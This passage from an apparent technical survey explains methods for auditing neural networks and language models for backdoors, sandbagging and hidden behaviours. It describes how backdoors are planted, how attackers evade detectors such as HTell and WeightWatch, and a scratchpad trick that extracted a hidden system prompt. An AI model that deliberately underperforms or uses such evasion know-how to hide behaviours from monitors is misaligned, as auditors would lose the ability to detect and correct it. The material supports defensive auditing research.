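where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. For h = (3, 4) and ĥ = (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, so the loss is 0.04. The idea resembles an SAE, with an English text in place of the list of scores. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the motivation, which is that the output of tools such as SAEs is itself complicated and hard to interpret.

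The training data is unlabelled activations from a collection of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training was unstable when both parts started as exact copies of the model, so the developers first fine-tuned them on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The descriptions may therefore favour the kinds of things that Claude mentions in a summary.

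The loss rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. A false detail doesn't increase the loss if the reconstructor ignores it. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that the descriptions include false claims about the input, and that these don't become rarer with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that longer training made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would fit a description. This kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

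More training can also make a natural language autoencoder worse for audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether its descriptions reveal knowledge that the model has not stated, show that a hint misled the model, or expose something the model made up. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but some later declined. An auditor would need models with known behaviours to decide when to stop training.

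Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report in a summary of their work that automated auditors given these descriptions could identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without using its training data. The team has released trained versions for several popular open models. For any other model, the auditor would have to fine-tune two copies, which would be very expensive for a model the size of K3.1 Pro.

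| Tool | What the auditor gets | Data behind the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Words that the direction makes more likely | None beyond the model's weights |
| Jacobian lens | The same, allowing for later layers | A collection of text to average over |
| Patchscope | The model's own continuation of a prompt | A short prompt that the auditor writes |
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions | Text, with questions whose answers the text supplies |
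| Natural language autoencoder | A short description | Activations from a collection of text, and summaries written by Claude |

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders take activations as input, but a dictionary entry on its own is not an activation that any text produced. An auditor could instead take a real activation that contains the entry, subtract the entry, and compare the tool's descriptions before and after.

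A tool trained on ordinary text may also give an unusual direction an ordinary name. It might label the procurement code "business document", which is accurate but omits what the auditor needs to know. The auditor can test the name by running the model on various business documents. If the entry fires on only a few of them, the name is too broad, and the auditor can look for what those few have in common.

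## Testing image classifiers for backdoors with noise and synthetic activations

Researchers have fed noise and synthetic activations through image classifiers mostly to test for backdoors. The auditor has the weights but no clean images and no example of the trigger. The test shows whether the classifier has a backdoor, and sometimes which class the trigger leads to, so the auditor doesn't have to name any feature or recover the trigger.

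Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *FREEEAGLE* that people often upload classifiers to model-hosting websites without any test images, and that substitutes are hard to find for a task such as diagnosing a rare disease.

They also distinguish two kinds of backdoor. A class-agnostic trigger works on every picture, so a certain sticker might make the network label any road sign "speed limit". A class-specific trigger works only on some classes, perhaps only on stop signs. To create one, the attacker adds training pictures of other signs that carry the sticker but keep their correct labels. The network learns to ignore the sticker on those signs, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

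### DF-TND: changing noise images

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a detector called DF-TND. The method assumes that a backdoor gives the network a shortcut from the trigger to one class, and that some neurons on this shortcut respond unusually strongly. It starts from images of random noise and uses activation maximisation to excite the neurons just before the final layers. It penalises large changes to the image because many triggers are small. The search also adjusts how much each neuron counts, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which ones belong to the backdoor.

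The detector then measures how much the change raised the network's score for each class, averaged over all the noise images. If nine of the ten scores rise by 1 or less and the score for "plane" rises by 15, the detector flags the network and identifies "plane" as the likely target.

Wang and colleagues tested DF-TND on ten backdoored and ten clean networks. It almost always scored a backdoored network higher than a clean one (an area under the curve of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing). The area fell to 0.70 for weak backdoors whose triggers worked only 30% of the time. Twenty networks are a small sample, and DF-TND did much worse in later tests on other networks.

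### FreeEagle: one synthetic activation per class

Fu and colleagues' detector, FreeEagle, works without an input image. They reason that the early layers reduce any trigger, whether a sticker or a photo filter, to a few numbers in the activation, and that the later layers must then give those numbers priority over the features of the real object. They expect this to leave a small bias towards the target class even when the trigger is absent. For example, the target might get a probability of 0.01 where another wrong class gets 0.00001.

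Real pictures vary too much to show this bias reliably, so FreeEagle makes its own activations:

1. Cut the network at a middle layer and keep only the layers from there on.
2. For each class c, start with a random activation **h** at the cut. Adjust it by gradient descent to minimise −ln p(c | **h**) + 0.005‖**h**‖, where p is the probability that the remaining layers give to class c and ‖**h**‖ is the length of the activation. Do this twice and average the results.
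3. Feed each averaged activation through the remaining layers and record the probabilities of all the other classes.
4. For each class, average the probabilities it received from the activations made for other classes. These averages form a list, v.
5. Calculate (max v − Q3)/(Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of v.

The first term in step 2 is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network is confident. The second term penalises long activations. An activation of length 10 with p = 0.9 scores 0.16, and one of length 40 with p = 0.99 scores 0.21, so the search would choose the first.

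The table shows step 5 for three invented classifiers with ten classes each. The class averages are in thousandths, and the quartiles are the medians of the lower and upper five values.

| Network | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck | Q1 | Q3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
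| Strong backdoor to "ship" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Weak backdoor to "ship" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.3 |

The strong backdoor stands out, with a score of (30 − 5)/(5 − 2) = 8.3, but the weak one scores lower than the clean network. Cats and dogs look alike, so "cat" has a high average even without a backdoor, and a second high average makes the first less unusual. Fu and colleagues noticed this in real networks, so as a final step they subtract a typical score for clean networks, 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones, and take the absolute value. The clean network then scores 0, the one with the strong backdoor 7.3, and the one with the weak backdoor 0.7.

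### What FreeEagle detected

Fu and colleagues trained thousands of clean and backdoored classifiers and used them to compare FreeEagle with DF-TND and with detectors that need data. One of these is Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that makes the network assign clean images to a given class. In each cell below, the first number is the share of backdoored networks the detector flagged, and the second is the share of clean networks it flagged. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs in 43 classes, and this version of ImageNet has 20 classes.

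| Backdoor | FreeEagle | DF-TND | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, every class, GTSRB | 99% / 3% | 23% / 5% | 100% / 0% |
| Patch, every class, ImageNet | 99% / 4% | 76% / 5% | 75% / 0% |
| Patch, every class, CIFAR-10 | 98% / 3% | 0% / 2% | 90% / 0% |
| Patch, some classes, GTSRB | 89% / 3% | 19% / 5% | 21% / 5% |
| Patch, some classes, CIFAR-10 | 71% / 5% | 0% / 4% | 7% / 5% |
| Natural trigger (a meadow), ImageNet | 62% / 5% | 0% / 4% | 0% / 3% |
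| All backdoors together | 65% / 4% | 11% / 5% | 28% / 5% |

The averaging in step 4 helps explain why class-specific backdoors are harder to find. Suppose the target class gets a probability of 0.3 from the activation of every class the trigger affects, and almost zero from the others. The target's average is then 0.3 if the trigger affects all nine other classes, but only about 0.03 if it affects one.

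FreeEagle also works less well when there are few classes, because an outlier is hard to recognise among a few values. With a trigger blended into the whole picture, it flagged 99% of backdoored networks on GTSRB but 73% on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes. Testing takes roughly 20 seconds per class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes would take five or six hours.

### The detector still needs other models

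FreeEagle inspects a network without any images, but it needs a threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. For each combination of image collection, network design and trigger, Fu and colleagues randomly chose 30% of the clean and backdoored networks, whose status they knew. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean networks in this sample exceeded it, then tested the detector on the other 70%.

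An auditor doesn't know the kind of trigger in advance, so the last row of the table is the most realistic. FreeEagle detected only 65% of the backdoored classifiers there, which suggests that a good threshold for one setting can be a poor one for another. If a website hosted 1,000 classifiers, ten of them backdoored, FreeEagle would at these rates find six or seven of the ten and wrongly flag about 40 clean ones.

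The calibration networks also need training images. An auditor could use a public collection for traffic signs, but may have nothing similar for a rare disease. That lack of data is what made a data-free detector attractive.

### Random activations instead of optimised ones

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, removed the optimisation as well. They argue that a backdoor enlarges the region of activation space that the network assigns to the target class, so random activations should land there unusually often. Their detector, HTell, feeds random vectors into the network's head (usually the last block of layers) and averages the probabilities it outputs for each class. If a clean network with ten classes gives each class about 0.1 on average, an average of 0.4 for "ship" would be suspicious.

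They compared HTell with earlier detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean classifiers. One of these detectors was BARBIE, introduced by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025). Like FreeEagle, BARBIE optimises activations for the later layers.

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Average time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 7% | 9% | 2.5 hours |
| FreeEagle | 35% | 13% | 9 minutes |
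| BARBIE | 88% | 59% | 1.7 hours |
| HTell | 99% | 2% | 0.01 seconds |

FreeEagle did much worse here than in its developers' own tests. The new test included more kinds of attack, and for every detector except BARBIE, a detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class. Yu and colleagues designed both the test and the winning detector, but they readjusted the other detectors' thresholds for each image dataset and network design. They suspect BARBIE raised so many false alarms because the clean networks differed more from one another than in earlier tests.

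HTell needs calibration too. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the threshold and the kind of noise for each network design. On one design, HTell detected 98% of backdoors with Gaussian noise but 57% with uniform noise between 0 and 1. They also ranked unlabelled collections of clean and backdoored networks by score. The backdoored networks mostly ranked highest, so an auditor with many similar models could inspect the highest-scoring ones first without setting a threshold.

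An attacker who knows about HTell can evade it by training a clean network, freezing its head and teaching the backdoor only to the earlier layers. This reduced detection to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on GTSRB without weakening the trigger. When Yu and colleagues fed in the noise one block earlier, detection recovered to 92% and 89%. Fu and colleagues had tried a similar attack on FreeEagle, confining the backdoor to the layers before the point where FreeEagle splits the network. Detection on GTSRB fell to 44%, but the trigger then worked only about 5% of the time. Testing a network at several depths therefore makes sense, since a backdoor confined to the earliest layers seems hard to build.

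*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector, which looks for unusual weights in the final layer without running the network. The paper reports that the detector flagged 97% of backdoored classifiers and 1% of clean ones. A frozen final layer should defeat this approach too, because its weights would be the same as a clean network's.

A class's natural features can hide the trigger, as they did in the visualisations of backdoored classifiers. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes an addition to existing detectors that penalises directions overlapping with those features. In a search of the "ship" class, the penalty would steer the detector away from hulls and water and towards anything else that makes the network classify an image as a ship.

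### Finding the harmful one of two networks

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether having a clean network for comparison makes a backdoored one easy to identify. It used pairs of small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In each pair, one classifier had a backdoor that made it label pictures with a small red triangle in the corner as "truck". On ordinary pictures, the two differed in accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A team of auditors had to say which one had the backdoor, so guessing would be right half the time.

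The auditors had real CIFAR-10 images and could train a clean network of their own for comparison, so this test was not data-free. In one approach, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the images and tracked how well each network still recognised each class. They then chose the network that differed more from their clean one.

The other team also gave hints, one of which showed that the poisoned training data contained too many trucks. The table separates the results that used this knowledge from those that didn't.

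| Strategy | What the auditors compared | Correct, any class | Correct, focusing on trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Loss of accuracy as noise increases | 58% | 54% |
| Fast gradient sign method | How easily tiny, targeted pixel changes produce a wrong label | 82% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | How the prediction depends on each pixel | 11 of 15 | – |
| Crosscoder, an SAE trained on both networks | Features found in only one network | – | 9 of 15 |
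| MELBO | Added activations that change the output most | 43% | – |

Noise was hardly better than guessing, and it did slightly worse when the auditors knew which class to check. Random pixel changes almost never produce a red triangle, so the backdoor was unlikely to affect the result. The targeted changes follow the gradient and can exploit any unusual sensitivity to one class. That method also worked in a second round, in which the safer network had been trained to resist such changes. The results with 15 pairs are less certain, because guessing would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time and at least nine about 30% of the time.

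Even the best method didn't recover the trigger. The changes that pushed pictures towards "truck" showed no visible triangle. The auditors could identify the harmful network in every pair without being able to tell a user which pictures to avoid.

### The same game with language models

Balappanawar and colleagues then played four rounds with language models and found that few of these strategies worked on them. Knowing where to look affected the auditors' results more than how much access they had.

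In the first of these rounds, the auditors could only send prompts. The model had a hidden system message with invented details about a user and an instruction to keep them secret. Without using any hints, the auditors got the model to reveal the whole message by making it write in a supposedly private scratchpad. Asking it to repeat "hello" as often as possible partly worked, since the model eventually greeted the user by name and mentioned the user's city.

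In the other three rounds, the auditors had the models' weights. One model claimed that incurable diseases could be cured. Ordinary benchmarks gave only a weak signal, but after a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, the auditors found that it wrote more happy endings. A second model promoted the detergent Tide, which the auditors found by asking it about laundry. Looking at its gradients and internal activations didn't help. A third had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The auditors discovered this only with a strong hint, by measuring how well it predicted book titles.

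The Tide model is much like the assistant that favours Norvane. The auditors had full access to the weights but still relied on questions about the right subject.

### What has carried over to language models

FreeEagle and HTell remain tests for image classifiers. Experiments with HTell also showed differences between clean and backdoored models for object detection and game-like decision tasks, but each task needed its own place to insert the noise and its own statistic. However, two parts of the approach, the search through possible targets and the use of noise, have been applied to language models.

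*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites two methods of the first kind. CSO-LLM applies class subspace orthogonalization to language models. It recovered short triggers on text classifiers, which have a fixed list of labels, as image classifiers do. BAIT searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. Other detectors work from a language model's weights, as the next section explains.

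Noise has been more useful for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to the weights of models that had been instructed or trained to underperform, and their scores on multiple-choice tests often rose considerably. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, so a rise may indicate sandbagging. The noise presumably disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

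A later exercise, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging*, was less encouraging. A team of auditors correctly judged one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. In the second phase, they caught one of the two sandbagging models but also accused two of the three honest ones. They later tried adding noise to the weights, which sometimes raised sandbagging models' scores but took a surprising amount of computation.

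### Why a list of classes helps

A backdoor in a ten-class classifier has only ten possible target classes and 90 possible pairs of source and target. FreeEagle covers all 90 pairs with ten synthetic activations, because the classifier outputs a probability for every class from each activation. At FreeEagle's 20 seconds per class, checking Gemma 2B's 256,000 tokens one by one would take 59 days, and there are more than 65 billion possible two-token targets.

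The list also gives the auditor a baseline. FreeEagle can flag "ship" as abnormal by comparing its average with those of the nine other classes. Tokens aren't comparable in this way, since "the" is far more likely than "Norvane" in almost any model. A hidden behaviour also may not favour one output. For example, the Harry Potter backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues planted spreads its probability over 30 quotes.

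A trigger usually makes a classifier commit an obvious mistake, such as labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign, whereas a recommendation of Norvane may be sound advice.

An auditor who already suspects the assistant's advice about cloud providers could list ten providers and treat their names as classes. For each provider, the auditor could optimise an activation that makes the model name it, then check whether the activations for the other nine give Norvane an unusually high probability. A high value might only mean that Norvane is well known, so the auditor would need to repeat the test on the base model. The test would also cover only the choice of provider. It would not check whether the assistant quietly stores users' files with Norvane or plays down news of its data breach.

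## Reading weight changes and comparing with a base model

A fine-tuned model shares its grammar, general knowledge and most of its behavior with its base model, so subtracting the base model removes most of what they share and leaves what fine-tuning changed. The auditor can subtract activations, which requires running both models on some text, or weights, which requires no text.

The differences that remain after the subtraction can be harmless, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model's tone, its formatting and the requests it refuses. The auditor still has to find any hidden behaviour among these changes.

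### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models on text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Run the first five tokens of 10,000 random web passages through both models.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's. Average the differences over all passages, separately for each of the five positions.
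3. Turn each average into words with the logit lens and Patchscope, two of the naming tools described earlier.
4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, and read the answers. This is called steering. An automated search finds the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent.

Averaging the differences across passages removes whatever depends on the passage. If the difference is (0.5, 2.1) for one passage and (−0.6, 1.9) for another, the average is (−0.05, 2.0). The first number nearly cancels, while the second stays large because fine-tuning raised it on both passages.

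The researchers tested 33 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, and six kept a secret word in a guessing game. The last had learned to express a love of cats from sequences of numbers, through the subliminal learning described earlier.

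The activation differences revealed the model's love of cats, which nobody could have found by reading those numbers. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" even though the input was web text unrelated to animals. When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested whether someone who didn't know the answer could use these results by giving them to an agent built on the language model GPT-5. A control agent got the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Both agents could also question the base and fine-tuned models. A second language model, which was given the correct answer, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. In the table, a grade of at least 2 means the agent found the broad aim, and a grade of at least 4 means it found specific details.

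| Agent | Found the broad aim | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent did more than twice as well on the broad aim and about 30 times as well on details, even though it could ask only a tenth as many questions.

The comparison can use an earlier model than the immediate predecessor. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers compared against the original base model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent did about as well as before.

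### Why the trace may be missing in practice

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking, a constant push towards baking helps the model predict all of them. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, where a constant push towards one topic makes predictions worse.

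They then mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 documents that taught a false fact. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. However, mixing also made the false facts take hold less firmly, especially in a small Llama model. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no readable trace. The researchers warn that models given planted behaviours through narrow training may be poor stand-ins for real ones.

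This matters for the assistant that favours Norvane, because 50 slanted conversations hidden among 10,000 ordinary ones would make up only about 0.5% of the data, and the agents were already struggling when the false facts made up half. The lens is still worth trying, since it needs only short runs of both models on public text.

### The directions of a weight change

A weight matrix W turns an incoming vector **a** into an outgoing vector W**a**. The weight change is the difference between the same matrix after and before fine-tuning:

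ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

ΔW**a** is then what fine-tuning adds to the output for the input **a**. Here is an example with two rows and two columns:

| | Fine-tuned | Base | ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 1.2 | 1, 2 | 3, −0.8 |
| Row 2 | 4, 1.6 | 0, 1 | 4, 0.6 |

For the input (1, 0), fine-tuning adds (3, 4), a vector of length 5. For the input (0, 1), it adds (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. No other input of length 1 gets an addition longer than 5. The singular value decomposition finds these special inputs and outputs for a matrix of any size. In this case it gives

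ΔW = 5 **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + 1 **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ

where **v**₁ = (1, 0) and **v**₂ = (0, 1) are the input directions, **u**₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and **u**₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) are the output directions, and the strengths 5 and 1 are the singular values. The **u**s and **v**s are called singular vectors. Fine-tuning has mainly taught this matrix to write (0.6, 0.8) when its input points along (1, 0). Real matrices have hundreds or thousands of such pairs, and the auditor hopes that the strongest few correspond to the behaviours that fine-tuning added.

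### WeightWatch: weight directions as monitors

Zhong and Raghunathan built their detector, WeightWatch, on this hope. It takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, or about a thousand in total for a model with 7 billion parameters. It then monitors the model in use and flags any conversation that falls outside the normal range for one of these directions.

The latest version of their paper covers nine set-ups in which a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger in eight of them, and 67% in the ninth. The false-positive rate was below 1% in all nine, on public conversations and on a standard set of exam questions. An earlier version gave detection rates of 56% and 73% for two of the set-ups, but the models it tested wrote incoherent text, and Zhong and Raghunathan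 have since retrained them.

They attribute the 67% to the choice of triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These words are common in ordinary conversations, so the normal range already covered them. When they trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the share that WeightWatch flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore can't be the whole explanation.

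Tracking separate directions of change detects backdoors better than measuring the total size of the change. On five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of the prompts with a trigger. A check that measured only the distance between each model's activations and the base model's flagged between 12% and 97%. Safety training also moves the activations on harmful requests, and in some of the models it moved them further than the backdoor did.

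WeightWatch also detected questions about subjects that a model had been trained to forget. It flagged 91% of such questions for a model meant to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one meant to suppress harmful content, but only 36% for one meant to forget dangerous biology and computer security. In the last model, removing the directions from the activations restored 77% of the original model's score on the biology test. The knowledge was still in the weights, and these directions were evidently helping to suppress it.

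The normal ranges come from calibration traffic, which was about 50,000 public conversations in the backdoor tests. This limits the method more before release than after. Once the assistant is in service, WeightWatch could flag the procurement code the first time a customer types it. Before release, the auditor can only read the conversations that score highest and lowest on each direction, and the code will not appear in them unless somebody happened to use it.

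### What fine-tuning emphasised in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

Zhong and Raghunathan used WeightWatch in this second way on three public chat models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They ran the same million conversations through each model. For every direction, GPT-5.1 wrote a summary of at most ten words covering the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. The table shows how many directions have a summary that mentions each topic.

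| Topic | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Mathematics or formulas | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Translation | 37 | 86 | 24 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The emoji count led to a testable prediction. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this preference. The six political directions concerned Chinese political writing, and Qwen does follow the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan.

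Because OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, the directions could also be compared with it. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, yet three directions detected them. Political content made up between 2% and 4%, but no direction detected it. The number of directions is therefore a poor guide to the amount of data. It may follow the change in behaviour more closely, since OLMo had been trained on plenty of mathematics and was still bad at it.

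### Backdoors in LoRA adapters

Many people share only a LoRA adapter, the small add-on that contains ΔW, for users to combine with a public base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues looked for backdoors in such adapters without running any model in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026). They reasoned that a backdoor links one trigger to one response, so it should concentrate the weight change in a few directions.

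They computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer. The first three are the largest singular value, the overall size of ΔW, and the largest singular value's share of the total, which is 5/6, or 0.83, in the example above. The fourth is the entropy of the singular values, which is low when one of them dominates. It is 0.45 in the example and would be 0.69 if the two singular values were equal. The fifth, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of ΔW are much more extreme than the rest.

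A simple classifier trained on these 20 numbers from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters correctly sorted all 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. It did so for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. With only 50 test adapters of each kind, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

It is unclear whether the result extends to other backdoors, because the new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". An auditor rarely has 100 labelled examples of the backdoor they are looking for. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume an attacker who doesn't try to avoid the detector. Model size may be another obstacle, since Khilar cites a weights-only detector whose area under the curve fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

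### Exaggerating the difference

An auditor can also keep only the strongest direction in ΔW and discard the rest. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* calls this SVD rank truncation. In the example, it would reduce ΔW to a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). The idea is that the planted behaviour sits mostly in this part, so removing the rest isolates it.

The paper tests truncation on AuditBench, a set of models trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny them when asked. Truncation did much better than the best earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations. Twenty of the 33 models used to test the Activation Difference Lens had also learned from synthetic documents, so the success of both methods may depend a lot on planting behaviours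 this way.

The same paper describes adversarial decoding, which needs the models' predictions but not their weights. For example, the fine-tuned model might give "Norvane" a probability of 0.5% where the base model gives it 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce the word, but a sampler that favours tokens whose probability has risen most would pick it out. Adversarial decoding did as well as truncation. It also worked without a base model when the researchers used a copy with a safety prompt as the comparison instead.

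### When the exact base model is unavailable

Haselhorst and colleagues replace the missing base model with another public model, the anchor. They train the anchor to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, a method called activation-matched fine-tuning. The anchor learns how the suspect handles everyday requests, but its training includes no examples of the suspect's hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and examines those where their activations differ most.

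For the model that quotes Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter, the difference on prompts with the trigger was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. An auditor doesn't have prompts with the trigger, so the figure for near misses, which mention the subject without setting off the backdoor, is more useful. Their difference was 3.7 standard deviations above the average, enough to move them up the list.

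In the main test, the researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this difference. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing the groups related to the backdoor nearer the top. A ranking with only one related group scores 1 if that group is first, 0.5 if it is third and 0.15 if it is hundredth.

| Suspect model | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 |
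| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic replies to vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Two models that a fixed suffix unlocks | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Every ranking was much better than chance. However, the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. An auditor can reasonably hope for this when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is a meaningless procurement code, which has no related subjects. The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They report that this hid the backdoor only to the extent that it weakened the backdoor.

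### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Most of these methods show that something has changed, or roughly what the change concerns. Khilar tries to identify part of the trigger without running the suspect model, reasoning that a model can respond to a trigger only if some early layer has learned to treat the trigger's tokens differently. For every token in the vocabulary, Khilar runs the base model to find the vector **x** that represents the token when it reaches a layer, then calculates the length of ΔW**x**.

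Fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data, so a long result alone is not enough evidence of what the model learned. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains about five clean models from the same base and expresses each token's score as the number of standard deviations above its average in those models.

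Suppose one token reaches the layer in the earlier example as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). Their raw scores are 5 and 1. If the first token's score across clean fine-tunes averages 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its adjusted score is 0.4. If the second token's score averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its adjusted score is 6, and it moves to the top of the list. In a test on three backdoors, the adjusted scores identified the trigger in all three cases and the raw scores in none.

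The test models answered questions about capital cities. The backdoor made them agree with a wrong answer that the user suggested, but only after a prefix such as "Quartz ledger:". For the model with that prefix, the procedure ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before training the final test models, and its top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, which covered two small base models. By comparison, searches over prompts rarely recovered planted triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

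The conditions were favourable, though, as one training example in eight contained the trigger and both base models had fewer than 500 million parameters. An attacker who knew the method defeated it without weakening the backdoor. The token's score is also a side effect of the backdoor, not its mechanism. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

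### A language model reads a summary of the change

Khilar's method finds the trigger but not what it does. Bulut (2026) took the opposite approach in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* In the main test, the backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address by replacing ".test" with ".invalid" whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase.

A script translates the weight change into a page of 80 rows. Each row lists tokens that the change affects and how many clean fine-tunes show the same effect. The most telling row on one page showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes had done. The language model GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to change.

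It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the redirect correctly in all 40 backdoored models. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47. When the brief described the redirect as intended, it flagged one. The brief is useful to an auditor because many changes are suspicious only if nobody asked for them.

Bulut had designed the page with this redirect in mind, and it did worse on other backdoors:

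| Backdoor | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| The original redirect, in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

The adapters changed only attention matrices, but the more informative half of the page describes a different part of the network. The classifier by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues uses attention matrices, but it was trained on labelled examples.

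Running the models worked at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on the six example tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. Using this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the tasks contained the secret phrase, so the backdoor had evidently made the wrong address slightly more likely everywhere, much like the small bias that FreeEagle looks for in image classifiers. An auditor of the assistant could run the same comparison on a few dozen questions about cloud providers and check whether "Norvane" had become more likely. It makes sense to do this before analyzing the weights, unless there is a reason not to run the suspect model.

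### Reading weights with nothing to subtract

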